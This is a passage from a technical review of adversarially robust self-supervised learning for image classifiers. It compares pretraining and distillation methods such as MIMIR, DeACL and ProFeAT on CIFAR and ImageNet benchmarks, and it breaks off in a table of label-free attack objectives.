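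The pattern on CIFAR-10 is similar. Adversarial training from scratch gave ViT-S only 26.17% accuracy under AutoAttack, since transformers are hard to train on small datasets. Starting from MAE gave 50.49%, and MIMIR gave 53.18%. These figures aren't comparable to the linear-probe scores above, because they come from full fine-tuning with labels and the training also used five million generated images.

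Xu and colleagues argue that pretraining supplies most of the final performance, because 5 or 10 epochs of adversarial fine-tuning do nearly as well as 100. But the adversarial fine-tuning is still essential for robustness. After five epochs of ordinary fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, MIMIR had 93.22% clean accuracy but only 0.55% accuracy under PGD. Ordinary fine-tuning also destroys the robustness of a supervised TRADES network, so this result doesn't prove that the pretrained features were fragile. A linear probe on the frozen encoder would be a better test of that.

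The fine-tuning may also hide weaknesses in the pretraining attack. For a tiny transformer on CIFAR-10 without the penalty, pretraining with one attack step gave slightly higher accuracy under PGD than pretraining with ten (46.28% versus 45.77%). BYORL, whose encoder gets no later adversarial training, lost nearly all its robustness when pretrained with a weak attack.

### Removing noise instead

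*Beyond Pretrained Features* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2023) pretrains with random noise instead of an attack. Its method, Noisy Image Modeling, adds heavy noise to the whole image and trains the network to recover the original. This doesn't make the features robust to attack, though it should make them insensitive to noise. After ordinary fine-tuning with labels on ImageNet, accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 was 0.00%, the same as for MAE.

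The reported robustness comes from keeping the decoder, which most methods throw away. At test time, the defence adds noise to the input image, removes it with the pretrained network, and passes the result to a classifier fine-tuned on denoised images. The added noise is far larger than the attacker's perturbation, so removing the noise tends to remove the perturbation too.

| Noise added at test time | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
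|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.58 | 0.00 |
| σ = 70 | 78.68 | 23.24 |
| σ = 140 | 70.69 | 33.70 |

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. A user can trade clean accuracy for robustness by changing σ, without retraining. The random noise also makes the model harder to attack, so a better attack might lower these scores, even though You and colleagues used the version of AutoAttack meant for randomized defences.

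They also ran 20 epochs of supervised adversarial training from different starting points. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 19.50% from scratch, 34.56% from MAE and 34.84% from the noise-trained network. Both kinds of pretraining helped a great deal, but learning to remove random noise gave almost no more robustness than learning to fill in missing patches.

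## Distillation from a non-robust self-supervised teacher

ACL, BYORL and the other joint methods run an attack at every step of a long self-supervised training run. DeACL, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains the teacher without attacks, then trains a robust student to match it.

### The procedure

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, training goes as follows:

1. Train an encoder with SimCLR for 1,000 epochs.
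2. Discard the head and freeze the encoder, which becomes the teacher. Copy its weights into the student.
3. Run each training image x through the teacher and use the resulting 512 numbers, t(x), as the target for that image.
4. Run five steps of PGD to find the image x′, within the perturbation budget, whose student features differ most from the target.
5. Update the student to lower the loss below, and repeat steps 3 to 5 for 100 epochs.

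L = −cos( s(x), t(x) ) − λ · cos( s(x′), s(x) )

Here s(x) and s(x′) are the student's feature vectors for the clean image and the attacked image. The first term is the distillation loss, which keeps the student's clean features close to the teacher's. The second is the smoothness loss, with weight λ = 2. The formula has the same structure as TRADES, but uses the teacher's vector instead of the label and cosine similarity instead of cross-entropy and KL divergence.

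The student starts as an exact copy of the teacher, so the first cosine is 1. Suppose the attack lowers the second cosine to 0.1. The loss is then −1 − 0.2 = −1.2. A student that matches the teacher less closely, with a first cosine of 0.8, but keeps the second at 0.9 under attack has a loss of −0.8 − 1.8 = −2.6. The loss therefore favours a student that departs from the teacher where this makes it more robust. On CIFAR-100, Addepalli and colleagues measured a similarity between student and teacher of 0.78 with both loss terms, compared with 0.94 when they distilled the same teacher without an attack.

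The weight λ controls how much clean accuracy the student loses. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 1 to 3, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 41.50% to 45.61% and clean accuracy fell from 81.81% to 78.11%. At 5, clean accuracy fell to 75.70%, and robust accuracy also fell slightly. They chose 2, which gives 45.31% accuracy under AutoAttack and 80.17% clean accuracy.

### How a fragile teacher can help

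An ordinary self-supervised encoder has almost no robustness to transfer to a student. Of the seven that Çağatan and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, none scored above 0.03% under one of their PGD attacks. But DeACL never runs an attacked image through the teacher, so the teacher's behaviour under attack doesn't affect the loss. The labels in supervised adversarial training contain no information about robustness either. In both cases, the robustness comes from the attack and the smoothness loss, and the labels or teacher's targets only keep the features informative.

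The teacher's features can replace labels because they already group images roughly by class. *Cluster-Guided Adversarial Perturbations for Robust Contrastive Learning* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2026) clustered SimCLR features with k-means and compared the clusters with the true classes. On CIFAR-10, an average of 81% of the images in a cluster belonged to its most common class, compared with 91% for features learned with labels. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 43% and 71%, so the features are a much poorer substitute for labels there.

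Fixed targets also prevent collapse, because a student that gives every image the same vector can't match targets that differ between images. The copied weights matter far less than the targets, since a student that started from random weights reached 44.63% under AutoAttack, only 0.7 points lower, and 79.47% on clean images.

A robust teacher would be somewhat better, if one were available. Addepalli and colleagues distilled two teachers on CIFAR-100 with a WideResNet-34-10, using a loss like DeACL's. The SimCLR teacher had 70.85% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy, and its student reached 50.71% clean accuracy and 24.63% robust accuracy under the GAMA attack. A supervised TRADES teacher had lower clean accuracy, 59.88%, but its student reached 54.86% clean and 27.17% robust. The TRADES teacher had also trained on labels, so its robustness may account for only part of the 2.5-point advantage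 in robust accuracy.

Semi-supervised adversarial training had already used much the same approach, with pseudo-labels from an ordinary, also non-robust, classifier as the targets. Zhang and colleagues note the parallel and cite an experiment by Uesato and colleagues in which pseudo-labelling worked better than adding a loss on the unlabelled images in a single stage. Zhang and colleagues conclude that pseudo-targets, whether labels or vectors, are enough to learn robust features from unlabelled images. That is probably too strong, since 3SAT later scored higher without a separately trained teacher.

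Pseudo-labels let the adversarial stage use extra images, while DeACL uses the same images in both stages and gains only from separating the objectives. A pseudo-label also trains the network toward a single class, which may be wrong, whereas a feature vector can place an image between two groups.

### Results

The table compares frozen ResNet-18 encoders under linear probing. Addepalli and colleagues also reran DeACL with a SimCLR teacher that they had tuned themselves.

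| Pretraining | CIFAR-10 clean (%) | CIFAR-10 PGD-20 (%) | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack (%) | CIFAR-100 clean (%) | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL | 77.88 | 42.87 | 39.13 | 47.51 | 16.33 |
| AdvCL | 80.85 | 50.45 | 42.57 | 48.34 | 19.78 |
| DeACL | 80.17 | 53.95 | 45.31 | 52.79 | 20.34 |
| DeACL, tuned teacher | 80.05 | 52.97 | 48.15 | 51.53 | 21.91 |
| Supervised TRADES | 83.74 | 49.35 | 47.60 | 59.07 | 23.14 |

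On CIFAR-10, DeACL is about six points more robust than ACL and nearly three more than AdvCL, and it doesn't use the ImageNet encoder that AdvCL relies on. It beats supervised TRADES by more than four points under PGD-20 but trails it by two under AutoAttack, so some of its apparent robustness comes from gradient masking. With the tuned teacher, the drop from PGD-20 to AutoAttack shrinks from 8.6 points to 4.8, and DeACL is slightly ahead of TRADES. It loses that lead on the larger WideResNet-34-10, and on CIFAR-100 it is behind TRADES with either teacher.

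After adversarial full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, DeACL scored 50.39% under AutoAttack and 83.95% on clean images. It still beat ACL, but by only 1.1 points, because fine-tuning with labels helps the weakest encoders most. On CIFAR-100 it scored 25.48% under AutoAttack, less than a point above AdvCL, though its clean accuracy was three points higher.

Whether a DeACL encoder transfers better than a supervised one depends on the pretraining data. With a linear layer fitted to STL-10, the DeACL encoder trained on CIFAR-10 had 30.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 22.26% for the supervised encoder. When both were trained on CIFAR-100, the supervised encoder was better, at 19.54% against 16.25%.

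Seo and colleagues pretrained directly on two datasets with larger images. On STL-10, DeACL scored 58.50% under AutoAttack, compared with 47.80% for DynACL++. On ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, DynACL++ scored higher than DeACL both under AutoAttack (19.42% to 17.40%) and on clean images (56.24% to 48.28%). So separating the two objectives doesn't always beat a good joint method.

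CGACL keeps the two stages and uses clusters of features to direct the attack. It reached 50.09% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 23.90% on ImageNet-100. On CIFAR-10, CGACL's adversarial stage lasts 200 epochs, twice as long as DeACL's, and it uses dual batch normalization, so the new attack may not account for the whole gain.

### Why two stages cost less than one

It may seem odd that training two networks is cheaper than training one. Zhang and colleagues explain it with a simple estimate. Let ordinary supervised training cost 1 unit. Self-supervised learning needs M times as many epochs, and adversarial training makes each epoch N times as expensive. With M = 10 and N = 7, the costs are:

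- joint training: M × N = 70 units
- two stages: M + N = 17 units

A joint method runs an attack in every epoch of its long training. DeACL runs its long self-supervised stage without attacks, and its adversarial stage can be about as short as supervised training because every image has a fixed target.

Addepalli and colleagues counted the forward or backward passes that each method makes per training image, including those for the teacher.

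| Method | Adversarial epochs | Attack steps | Adversarial passes | Teacher passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised TRADES | 110 | 10 | 1,210 | – | 1,210 |
| RoCL | 1,000 | 5 | 6,000 | – | 6,000 |
| ACL | 1,000 | 5 | 12,000 | – | 12,000 |
| AdvCL | 1,000 | 5 | 12,000 | 1,000 | 13,000 |
| DeACL | 100 | 5 | 700 | 1,000 | 1,700 |

By this count, DeACL needs about a seventh as much computation as ACL and 40% more than TRADES. The count is rough; for example, it assumes one pass per epoch for the teacher, although SimCLR processes two views of every image. Doubling the teacher's passes would bring DeACL's total to 2,700, still less than a quarter of ACL's.

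Measured times show a similar saving on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues report pretraining times of 0.45 GPU-days for DeACL, 2.65 for ACL, 3.18 for RoCL and 12.60 for AdvCL. They don't specify whether DeACL's figure includes training the teacher, and the comparison would be unfair if it covered only the adversarial stage.

The figure of 0.45 GPU-days (10.8 hours) almost certainly covers both stages of DeACL. Addepalli and colleagues timed an epoch of the adversarial stage at 51 seconds on a ResNet-18, or about 1.4 hours for 100 epochs. Seo and colleagues later measured 9.34 hours for all of DeACL on one older graphics card. SimCLR pretraining for CGACL took 7.36 hours on the same card, which would leave about two hours for DeACL's adversarial stage. The papers used different hardware, but the difference is hardly large enough to explain a gap between two hours and eleven.

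On Seo and colleagues' GPU, DynACL took 52.49 hours on CIFAR-10, more than five times as long as DeACL. The relative saving was much smaller on ImageNet-100, where DeACL took 205 hours and DynACL took 241. SimCLR pretraining alone took 191 hours on ImageNet-100, so training the teacher accounts for nearly all of DeACL's time. DynACL probably ran for fewer epochs on ImageNet-100, since it took only 1.3 times as long as plain SimCLR, compared with seven times as long on CIFAR-10. The time saved by training in two stages therefore depends on how long a joint method needs to train.

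### Self-supervised settings in the adversarial stage

Training in two stages also lets each objective use its own settings. Zhang and colleagues applied the settings of self-supervised learning to the adversarial stage one at a time. Strong augmentation hurt performance the most, and a projection head lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by about three points. The table shows their tests of weight decay and collapse prevention on CIFAR-10.

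| Adversarial stage | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-20 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay 0.000001 | 81.88 | 40.45 | 34.77 |
| Weight decay 0.0001 | 80.21 | 52.39 | 43.26 |
| Weight decay 0.0005 (DeACL) | 80.17 | 53.95 | 45.31 |
| Weight decay 0.001 | 78.24 | 53.32 | 43.07 |
| Weight decay 0.005 | 55.76 | 33.45 | 24.80 |
| Weight decay 0.0005, with a contrastive term | 72.19 | 39.32 | 34.18 |

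The best weight decay was 0.0005, which earlier work also found best for supervised adversarial training on CIFAR-10. With 0.00001, the usual value for SimCLR, accuracy under PGD-20 fell to 44.21%. With 0.000001, the value used in RoCL and ACL, the student lost more than ten points under AutoAttack while its clean accuracy rose slightly, which is consistent with robust overfitting.

The contrastive term is more revealing because it changes the objective itself. With it, the student lost 11 points under AutoAttack and eight points of clean accuracy, probably because the term pushes apart images that the teacher had placed close together, including images of the same class. DeACL's targets already prevent collapse, so the term has no benefit to offset this harm. This would support the false-negative explanation, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test a version that spares images of the same class.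 They also report only one version of the term, and a smaller weight might do less harm.

The penalties are not additive in a joint method. ACL uses all four self-supervised settings and still scores 39.13%, more than DeACL does with only the smallest weight decay or only the contrastive term. Joint training may benefit from settings that DeACL's student doesn't need. For instance, ACL has no teacher, so it needs negatives to avoid collapsing.

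### Which teachers work best

DeACL makes it easy to compare self-supervised methods because its adversarial stage is the same for every teacher. Zhang and colleagues compared them on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, and Addepalli and colleagues on CIFAR-100 with a WideResNet-34-10, using ProFeAT with a newly initialized projection head on the student. The comparisons also include SimSiam, a simpler relative of BYOL without the slowly updated copy, and Barlow Twins and VICReg, which prevent collapse by reducing the correlation between features.

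| Teacher | Negatives | CIFAR-10 student, clean (%) | CIFAR-10 student, AutoAttack (%) | CIFAR-100 teacher, clean (%) | CIFAR-100 student, clean (%) | CIFAR-100 student, GAMA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | Yes | 80.17 | 45.31 | 67.98 | 62.20 | 26.13 |
| MoCoV2 | Yes | 80.56 | 46.29 | – | – | – |
| MoCoV3 | Yes | – | – | 72.48 | 65.57 | 26.65 |
| BYOL | No | 80.89 | 44.14 | 72.97 | 63.19 | 26.82 |
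| SimSiam | No | – | – | 68.60 | 63.46 | 26.69 |
| VICReg | No | 82.10 | 43.65 | – | – | – |
| Barlow Twins | No | 80.88 | 41.31 | 67.74 | 60.69 | 24.48 |
| DINO | No | – | – | 68.75 | 60.61 | 24.80 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that contrastive teachers tend to give more robust students, possibly with slightly lower clean accuracy. The CIFAR-100 results don't support this as a general rule, since BYOL and SimSiam did as well as MoCoV3 and slightly better than SimCLR. Barlow Twins gave the least robust student in both comparisons.

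Teachers with similar clean accuracy can produce students that differ in robustness. On CIFAR-100, the Barlow Twins and SimCLR teachers were almost equally accurate, but their students' accuracy under attack differed by 1.65 points. For DINO and SimSiam, whose accuracy was also nearly equal, the gap was 1.9 points. Neither paper establishes what the better teachers have in common. Addepalli and colleagues warn against ranking the methods by these results, because they used default settings for every teacher in the table and tuning could change the order.

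Training the same teacher for longer has a much clearer effect. Addepalli and colleagues varied how long the SimCLR teacher was trained on CIFAR-100 and ran the full ProFeAT method using each resulting teacher.

| Teacher epochs | Teacher clean (%) | Student clean (%) | Student GAMA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55.73 | 49.37 | 20.86 |
| 200 | 65.43 | 56.16 | 24.15 |
| 500 | 69.27 | 59.62 | 26.75 |
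| 1,000 | 70.85 | 61.05 | 27.41 |

Although every teacher here is an ordinary SimCLR encoder, training the teacher longer raises the student's robust accuracy by more than six points. Better targets help the student classify more unattacked images correctly, and an image it misclassifies without an attack can't count as robust.

Most of the gain comes in the first 500 epochs. Stopping there would cut ProFeAT's total from 1,800 passes to 1,300, close to the total for supervised TRADES, but would lower robust accuracy by 0.66 points and clean accuracy by 1.4 points.

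## The projection head in distillation

DeACL trains a student to reproduce the final feature vector of a SimCLR teacher. The teacher learned to match altered copies of the same photograph, but the student's features have to support a classifier that resists attack. Addepalli and colleagues argue that copying the teacher too closely therefore harms the student. Their method, ProFeAT, adds a projection head after the student's features. The head can do much of the copying, so the features before it can differ more from the teacher's.

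### How copying can lose information

The last layers of a network specialize in its training task, while earlier layers keep information that the task doesn't need. Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Guillotine Regularization* with computer-rendered objects under a spotlight. They used labeled images to train a network to predict an object's rotation, then fitted linear models to each layer's features to predict the rotation and the spotlight's position. The last layer gave the best predictions of rotation, but layers three to five steps earlier gave the best predictions of the spotlight's position.

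The same paper connects this to the projection heads of self-supervised learning. Bordes and colleagues changed SimCLR's positive pairs to images of the same class, so that the pretraining task matched classification. A linear classifier then did better on the head's output than on the encoder's features, the reverse of the usual result. A head therefore seems to help most when pretraining and the later task differ.

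Addepalli and colleagues apply this idea to distillation. They argue that most features in the teacher's last layer serve the teacher's own training task and few help separate classes. Cosine similarity gives the most weight to the features that make up most of the vector. Suppose the teacher's vector for an image is (3, 3, 3, 1), and only the last number helps distinguish two classes. A student that outputs (3, 3, 3, 0) has lost that information, yet its cosine similarity to the teacher is 0.98.

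From this they derive two hypotheses:

- A student does better when the teacher's training objective matches the student's eventual goal. In ordinary training that goal is clean accuracy, and in adversarial training it is both clean and robust accuracy.
- A student does better when the loss that trains its features matches the loss that trains the linear classifier on top of them.

### Tests without an attack

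They first tested both hypotheses in ordinary distillation, on CIFAR-100 with a WideResNet-34-10 as teacher and student. The student's encoder learned only from its cosine similarity to the teacher.

| Teacher | Teacher accuracy (%) | Head on student | Target for the student's linear layer | Student accuracy (%) | Similarity of features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 70.85 | No | Labels | 64.90 | 0.94 |
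| SimCLR | 70.85 | No | Teacher's class scores | 68.49 | 0.94 |
| Supervised | 80.86 | No | Labels | 80.40 | 0.94 |
| Supervised, less well trained | 69.96 | No | Labels | 71.73 | 0.98 |
| SimCLR | 70.85 | Yes | Labels | 73.14 | 0.19 |

The SimCLR student was six points less accurate than its teacher, while the supervised teacher's student lost less than half a point. The supervised teacher's higher accuracy doesn't explain this difference, because a second supervised teacher, about as accurate as SimCLR, produced a student slightly more accurate than itself. The SimCLR student and the first supervised student also matched their teachers equally closely, at 0.94, so the same copying error reduced accuracy far more with SimCLR. One would expect this if class information makes up only a small part of SimCLR's vectors.

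To test the hypothesis about matching losses, Addepalli and colleagues used labels to train a linear classifier on the teacher's features. They then trained the student's linear layer to reproduce the teacher's class scores, again using cosine similarity. This raised accuracy by 3.6 points. They attribute the gain to the teacher's classifier amplifying the sparse class features, which makes them easier for the student's classifier to use. But class scores contain more information than labels, such as which wrong classes an image resembles, so the gain may come from these richer targets rather than from matching the two losses.

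Adding a small trainable projection head with random initial weights had the largest effect. It raised the student's accuracy by more than eight points, to above the teacher's. The head's output had a similarity of 0.92 to the teacher, and a linear classifier on that output reached only 64.67%, almost the same as for the student without a head. Copying the teacher still loses information, but the loss now occurs in the head, which the user discards after training.

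The fall in feature similarity to 0.19 may overstate how far the students moved away from the teacher. Cosine similarity compares two vectors number by number, so a student that computed the same features as the teacher but stored them in a different order could still score low. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of Projectors in Knowledge Distillation*, used CKA, a similarity measure that ignores the order of the features, and found that a projection head made the student more similar to the teacher in ordinary supervised distillation. They suggest that the head frees the student from matching exact numbers and lets it learn more of the teacher's overall structure. Addepalli and colleagues report only cosine similarity, so their students may have moved away from the teacher or may encode much the same information differently.

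Heads helped much less in the supervised experiments. Chen, Wang and colleagues gave teacher and student feature vectors of equal length, so the head wasn't needed to make the sizes match. On CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy from 73.66% to 75.14% for one pair of networks and from 73.76% to 73.84% for another. The second gain is smaller than the variation between runs. The mismatch account predicts a small gain here, since a supervised teacher is already trained for the student's task. However, these students also trained on labels, and Chen, Wang and colleagues think the head helps by separating the classification and distillation losses, which otherwise compete for the same features. *Understanding the Role of the Projector in Knowledge Distillation* (2023) proposes another explanation, that the head's weights store information about earlier training images and the correlations between their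 features.

### Tests with adversarial training

Addepalli and colleagues repeated the tests with DeACL's loss.

| Teacher | Head on student | Target for the student's linear layer | Clean accuracy (%) | GAMA (%) | Similarity of features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | No | Labels | 50.71 | 24.63 | 0.78 |
| SimCLR | No | Teacher's class scores | 54.48 | 23.20 | 0.78 |
| Supervised TRADES | No | Labels | 54.86 | 27.17 | 0.94 |
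| SimCLR | Yes | Labels | 57.51 | 24.10 | 0.18 |

Only the TRADES teacher improved both clean and robust accuracy, and it can't be used without labels. The projection head raised clean accuracy by 6.8 points and lowered robust accuracy by half a point. Training the linear layer on the teacher's scores raised clean accuracy by 3.8 points and lowered robust accuracy by 1.4. The paper says this second change also improved robust accuracy, but its own figures show a drop. The results therefore support the hypothesis about matching losses only for clean accuracy.

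Mismatched objectives can't explain all of the lost clean accuracy either. The TRADES teacher had 59.88% clean accuracy and closely matched the student's goal, but its student still lost five points. Some of the drop probably comes from the smoothness loss, which also lowers clean accuracy in supervised training.

### The ProFeAT loss

The complete ProFeAT method reuses the projection head that SimCLR trained along with the teacher, attaching it to both the teacher and the student and keeping it frozen. For a WideResNet-34-10, the head maps the encoder's 640-dimensional output through a 640-unit hidden layer to 256 dimensions.

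Let t(x) and s(x) be the teacher's and student's features for an image x, let x′ be the attacked image, and let h be the head. The loss has one part for the features and one for the head's output:

L_feature = −cos( s(x), t(x) ) − β · cos( s(x′), s(x) )

L_head = −cos( h(s(x)), h(t(x)) ) − β · cos( h(s(x′)), h(s(x)) )

L = ½ · ( L_feature + L_head )

L_feature has the same form as DeACL's loss, and L_head repeats it after the head. The weight β is 8.

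Addepalli and colleagues apply both the distillation and smoothness terms at both the features and the head's output, because they found that restricting each term to one level made training unstable. In principle, distillation belongs only at the head's output, where copying the teacher does less harm, and smoothness only at the features, which the later classifier will use.

The balance between the two levels matters little as long as both contribute. Results were stable when the feature loss made up 25% to 75% of the total. Using only one level lowered clean accuracy, and using only the feature level lowered it more.

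Training otherwise follows DeACL's procedure, except that the student sees strongly augmented images and the PGD attack uses both the student's features and its head output. After training, the user discards the head.

The projection head adds only 1.25% to the parameter count of the WideResNet and 4.35% to that of a ResNet-18, and an epoch takes the same time as in DeACL.

### Where to put the head

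Addepalli and colleagues tried several combinations of heads on CIFAR-100 with a WideResNet-34-10. All rows use ProFeAT's augmentations.

| Student's head | Teacher's head | Clean accuracy (%) | GAMA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 55.35 | 27.86 |
| Trainable, random start | None | 63.07 | 26.57 |
| Trainable, pretrained start | None | 62.89 | 26.57 |
| Frozen, pretrained | None | 40.43 | 22.23 |
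| Trainable, random start | Same head as student | 53.43 | 27.23 |
| Trainable, pretrained start | Same head as student | 54.60 | 27.41 |
| Trainable, pretrained start | Frozen, pretrained | 58.18 | 27.73 |
| Frozen, pretrained | Frozen, pretrained (ProFeAT) | 61.05 | 27.41 |

Using a frozen head on only the student was much worse than using no head, probably because the two parts of the loss conflict. The feature loss pulls s(x) towards t(x), while the head loss pulls h(s(x)) towards t(x). Both losses can be low only if the head leaves the student's features nearly unchanged, and a frozen SimCLR head doesn't do that.

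A single trainable head shared by both networks failed for another reason. The head can collapse, as Addepalli and colleagues observed, which makes the student and teacher outputs match perfectly. The loss on those outputs then provides no training signal, so only the feature loss remains useful, and accuracy ends up close to that of training without heads.

A trainable head on the student alone gave the highest clean accuracy, whether it started from random or pretrained weights. Addepalli and colleagues freeze ProFeAT's head to stop it from becoming an identity mapping, which would pass the features through unchanged and bring back direct copying. That evidently didn't happen with a trainable head on the student alone. But with heads on both networks, freezing the student's head raised clean accuracy from 58.18% to 61.05% and lowered robustness by 0.3 points.

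They chose the two frozen heads as the best compromise. Compared with a randomly initialized trainable head on the student, they lose 2.0 points of clean accuracy and gain 0.8 points of robust accuracy. Someone who cares more about clean accuracy could reasonably choose the trainable head, which also works when the teacher's original head is unavailable. The version with no head was the most robust in the table.

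### Linear and non-linear heads

The head's shape also matters. In the next comparison, each frozen head was also part of SimCLR pretraining, so the teacher's accuracy varies slightly.

| Head | Layer sizes | Teacher clean (%) | Student clean (%) | Student GAMA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 70.85 | 55.35 | 27.86 |
| Linear | 640–256 | 68.08 | 53.35 | 27.47 |
| Two layers (ProFeAT) | 640–640–256 | 70.85 | 61.05 | 27.41 |
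| Two layers, larger output | 640–640–640 | 69.88 | 61.24 | 27.36 |
| Two layers, wide middle | 640–2048–640 | 70.96 | 61.76 | 26.66 |
| Two layers, narrow middle | 640–256–640 | 69.37 | 57.87 | 27.56 |
| Three layers | 640–640–640–256 | 70.71 | 60.37 | 27.37 |

A linear head gave almost no benefit. The student trained with it was 14.7 points less accurate than the teacher, compared with 15.5 points without a head and 9.8 with ProFeAT's head. One likely reason is that a frozen linear head can only mix and reweight the features, so matching its output is still much like matching the features directly. A non-linear head can map different features to similar outputs, which gives the student more freedom.

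Chen, Wang and colleagues also found that non-linearity helps in supervised distillation. Their method averages three one-layer heads, and removing the non-linear step from each lowered accuracy by about one point for both teacher-student pairs. Deeper heads did worse. For one pair, accuracy fell from 75.14% with a one-layer head to 74.30% with a four-layer head, perhaps because a deep head can fit the teacher's features without the student learning much. ProFeAT's third layer also lowered clean accuracy, by only 0.7 points.

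### Clean accuracy from the head, robustness from augmentation

ProFeAT makes three main changes to DeACL. It adds projection heads, uses stronger augmentation for the student, and introduces a new training attack. Addepalli and colleagues tested every combination of these changes on CIFAR-100 with a WideResNet-34-10.

| Heads | New augmentation | New attack | Clean accuracy (%) | GAMA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
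| No | No | No (DeACL) | 52.90 | 24.66 |
| Yes | No | No | 57.66 | 25.04 |
| No | Yes | No | 52.83 | 27.13 |
| No | No | Yes | 51.80 | 24.77 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 55.35 | 27.86 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 56.57 | 25.29 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 62.01 | 26.89 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes (ProFeAT) | 61.05 | 27.41 |

The table covers all eight combinations of the three changes, so each change can be measured in four comparisons that hold the other two fixed. On average, the heads add 6.1 points of clean accuracy and less than 0.1 points of robust accuracy. The augmentation adds 3.1 points of clean accuracy and 2.4 points of robust accuracy. The new attack adds 0.4 points of robust accuracy and leaves clean accuracy almost unchanged. So nearly all of ProFeAT's robustness advantage over DeACL comes from the augmentation, and most of its clean accuracy advantage comes from the heads.

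With DeACL's attack, the heads also raise clean accuracy more under strong augmentation (9.2 points) than under weak augmentation (4.8 points).

The heads improve clean accuracy a lot without improving robustness, whereas training the teacher for longer improved both. With the new augmentation and attack but no heads, about 50% of the images that the student classifies correctly are still classified correctly under GAMA. Adding the heads lowers this to 45%. Evidently, most of the images that the heads help the student get right are easy to attack.

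Adding projection heads to the otherwise complete ProFeAT raised clean accuracy by 5.7 points and lowered robust accuracy by less than half a point. This is a better trade-off than lowering the smoothness weight in DeACL on CIFAR-10, which reduced robust accuracy slightly more than it raised clean accuracy. The datasets and attacks differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the heads do more than trade robustness for accuracy.

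Part of the gain in clean accuracy depends on testing with a linear classifier. Addepalli and colleagues also tested both methods with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns each image the most common class among the ten training images with the closest features.

| Dataset and classifier | DeACL clean (%) | ProFeAT clean (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, linear | 83.60 | 87.44 |
| CIFAR-10, nearest neighbours | 87.00 | 87.38 |
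| CIFAR-100, linear | 52.90 | 61.05 |
| CIFAR-100, nearest neighbours | 56.82 | 58.09 |

With nearest-neighbour classification, ProFeAT's lead shrinks from 8.2 points to 1.3 on CIFAR-100 and almost disappears on CIFAR-10. DeACL's features therefore contain class information that a linear layer can't easily use. This fits the argument that copying makes class features sparse, although the two methods also differ in augmentation and attack. ProFeAT's features may also be better organized for linear classification without containing much more class information.

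### The opposite result in DeACL

Zhang and colleagues had already tried a projection head in DeACL's adversarial stage, on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, and found that it did harm.

| DeACL's adversarial stage | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-20 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a head | 80.17 | 53.95 | 45.31 |
| With a head | 78.80 | 50.60 | 42.48 |

The lower clean accuracy is harder to reconcile with ProFeAT's results than the lower robustness is. In ProFeAT's component test, heads raised clean accuracy in all four comparisons. They reduced robust accuracy in two of the four, by less than half a point.

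The most likely cause is the way Zhang and colleagues attached the head. Their main paper says only that they added a projector, and the ProFeAT setups that fit that description range from 40% to 63% clean accuracy. Both versions with a shared trainable head lowered clean and robust accuracy, as did a frozen head on the student alone. DeACL's result shows the same pattern.

The position of the loss could also explain some of the lost robustness. If the whole loss is applied to the head's output, it doesn't directly constrain the features that the classifier later uses. In ProFeAT, applying the loss only after the heads gave 26.90% robust accuracy, about a point lower than using no heads. But clean accuracy was 59.65%, more than four points higher than with no heads, so the position of the loss doesn't explain the drop in clean accuracy in DeACL.

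Differences in augmentation and attack are unlikely to be responsible, because when Addepalli and colleagues added only the heads and their loss to DeACL, clean accuracy rose by 4.8 points and robust accuracy by 0.4. The methods' different smoothness weights might matter, but neither paper tests how the weight interacts with the head.

The dataset probably matters as well. Seo and colleagues found that clusters of SimCLR features match the true classes much better on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100, so on CIFAR-10 the teacher's objective is closer to the student's and a head has less mismatch to correct. Addepalli and colleagues also expect smaller networks to benefit less from a head, because they overfit the teacher's task less. Either difference could shrink the benefit of a head, but neither explains why a head would do harm.

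On the same dataset and network, the complete ProFeAT method is slightly less robust than DeACL with the same teacher, though its clean accuracy is 1.6 points higher. Adding only ProFeAT's two frozen heads to DeACL in this setting would show whether the heads caused the drop in robustness, but neither paper reports that experiment.

There appears to be no independent replication from 2025 or 2026 of ProFeAT's head experiments, although Addepalli and colleagues have published their code. In 3SAT, Fang and colleagues compare their method with RoCL, ACL, AdvCL, DynACL and two others, but not with DeACL or ProFeAT. The conference slides for ASTrA, by Chhipa and colleagues, list DeACL among existing methods but not ProFeAT.

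*Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (2024) independently tested DeACL on a vision transformer pretrained with DINO. DeACL made the encoder more resistant to attacks on its features, but PGD attacks on the complete classifier still succeeded on most datasets. The paper attributes this to differences between the datasets used for pretraining, distillation and testing. ProFeAT's experiments with the projection head all used CIFAR-100, so they did not examine this kind of mismatch.

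## Attack and training losses on features

DeACL and ProFeAT train on attacked images without using labels, so the attack cannot search for the pixel changes that most increase the classification error. It must use another measure of damage, usually how far the image's features have moved. The choice of measure affects what the encoder learns to resist.

### Attack objectives without labels

The table gives the four main objectives, where s is the encoder being trained, t is the frozen teacher, and s₀ is a frozen copy of the encoder from before adversarial training. For each objective, PGD searches for an attacked image x′ within the perturbation budget around the clean image x.

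| Aim of the attack | Objective | Used in |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the contrastive loss | maximize L_con(x′) | RoCL, ACL, AdvCL |
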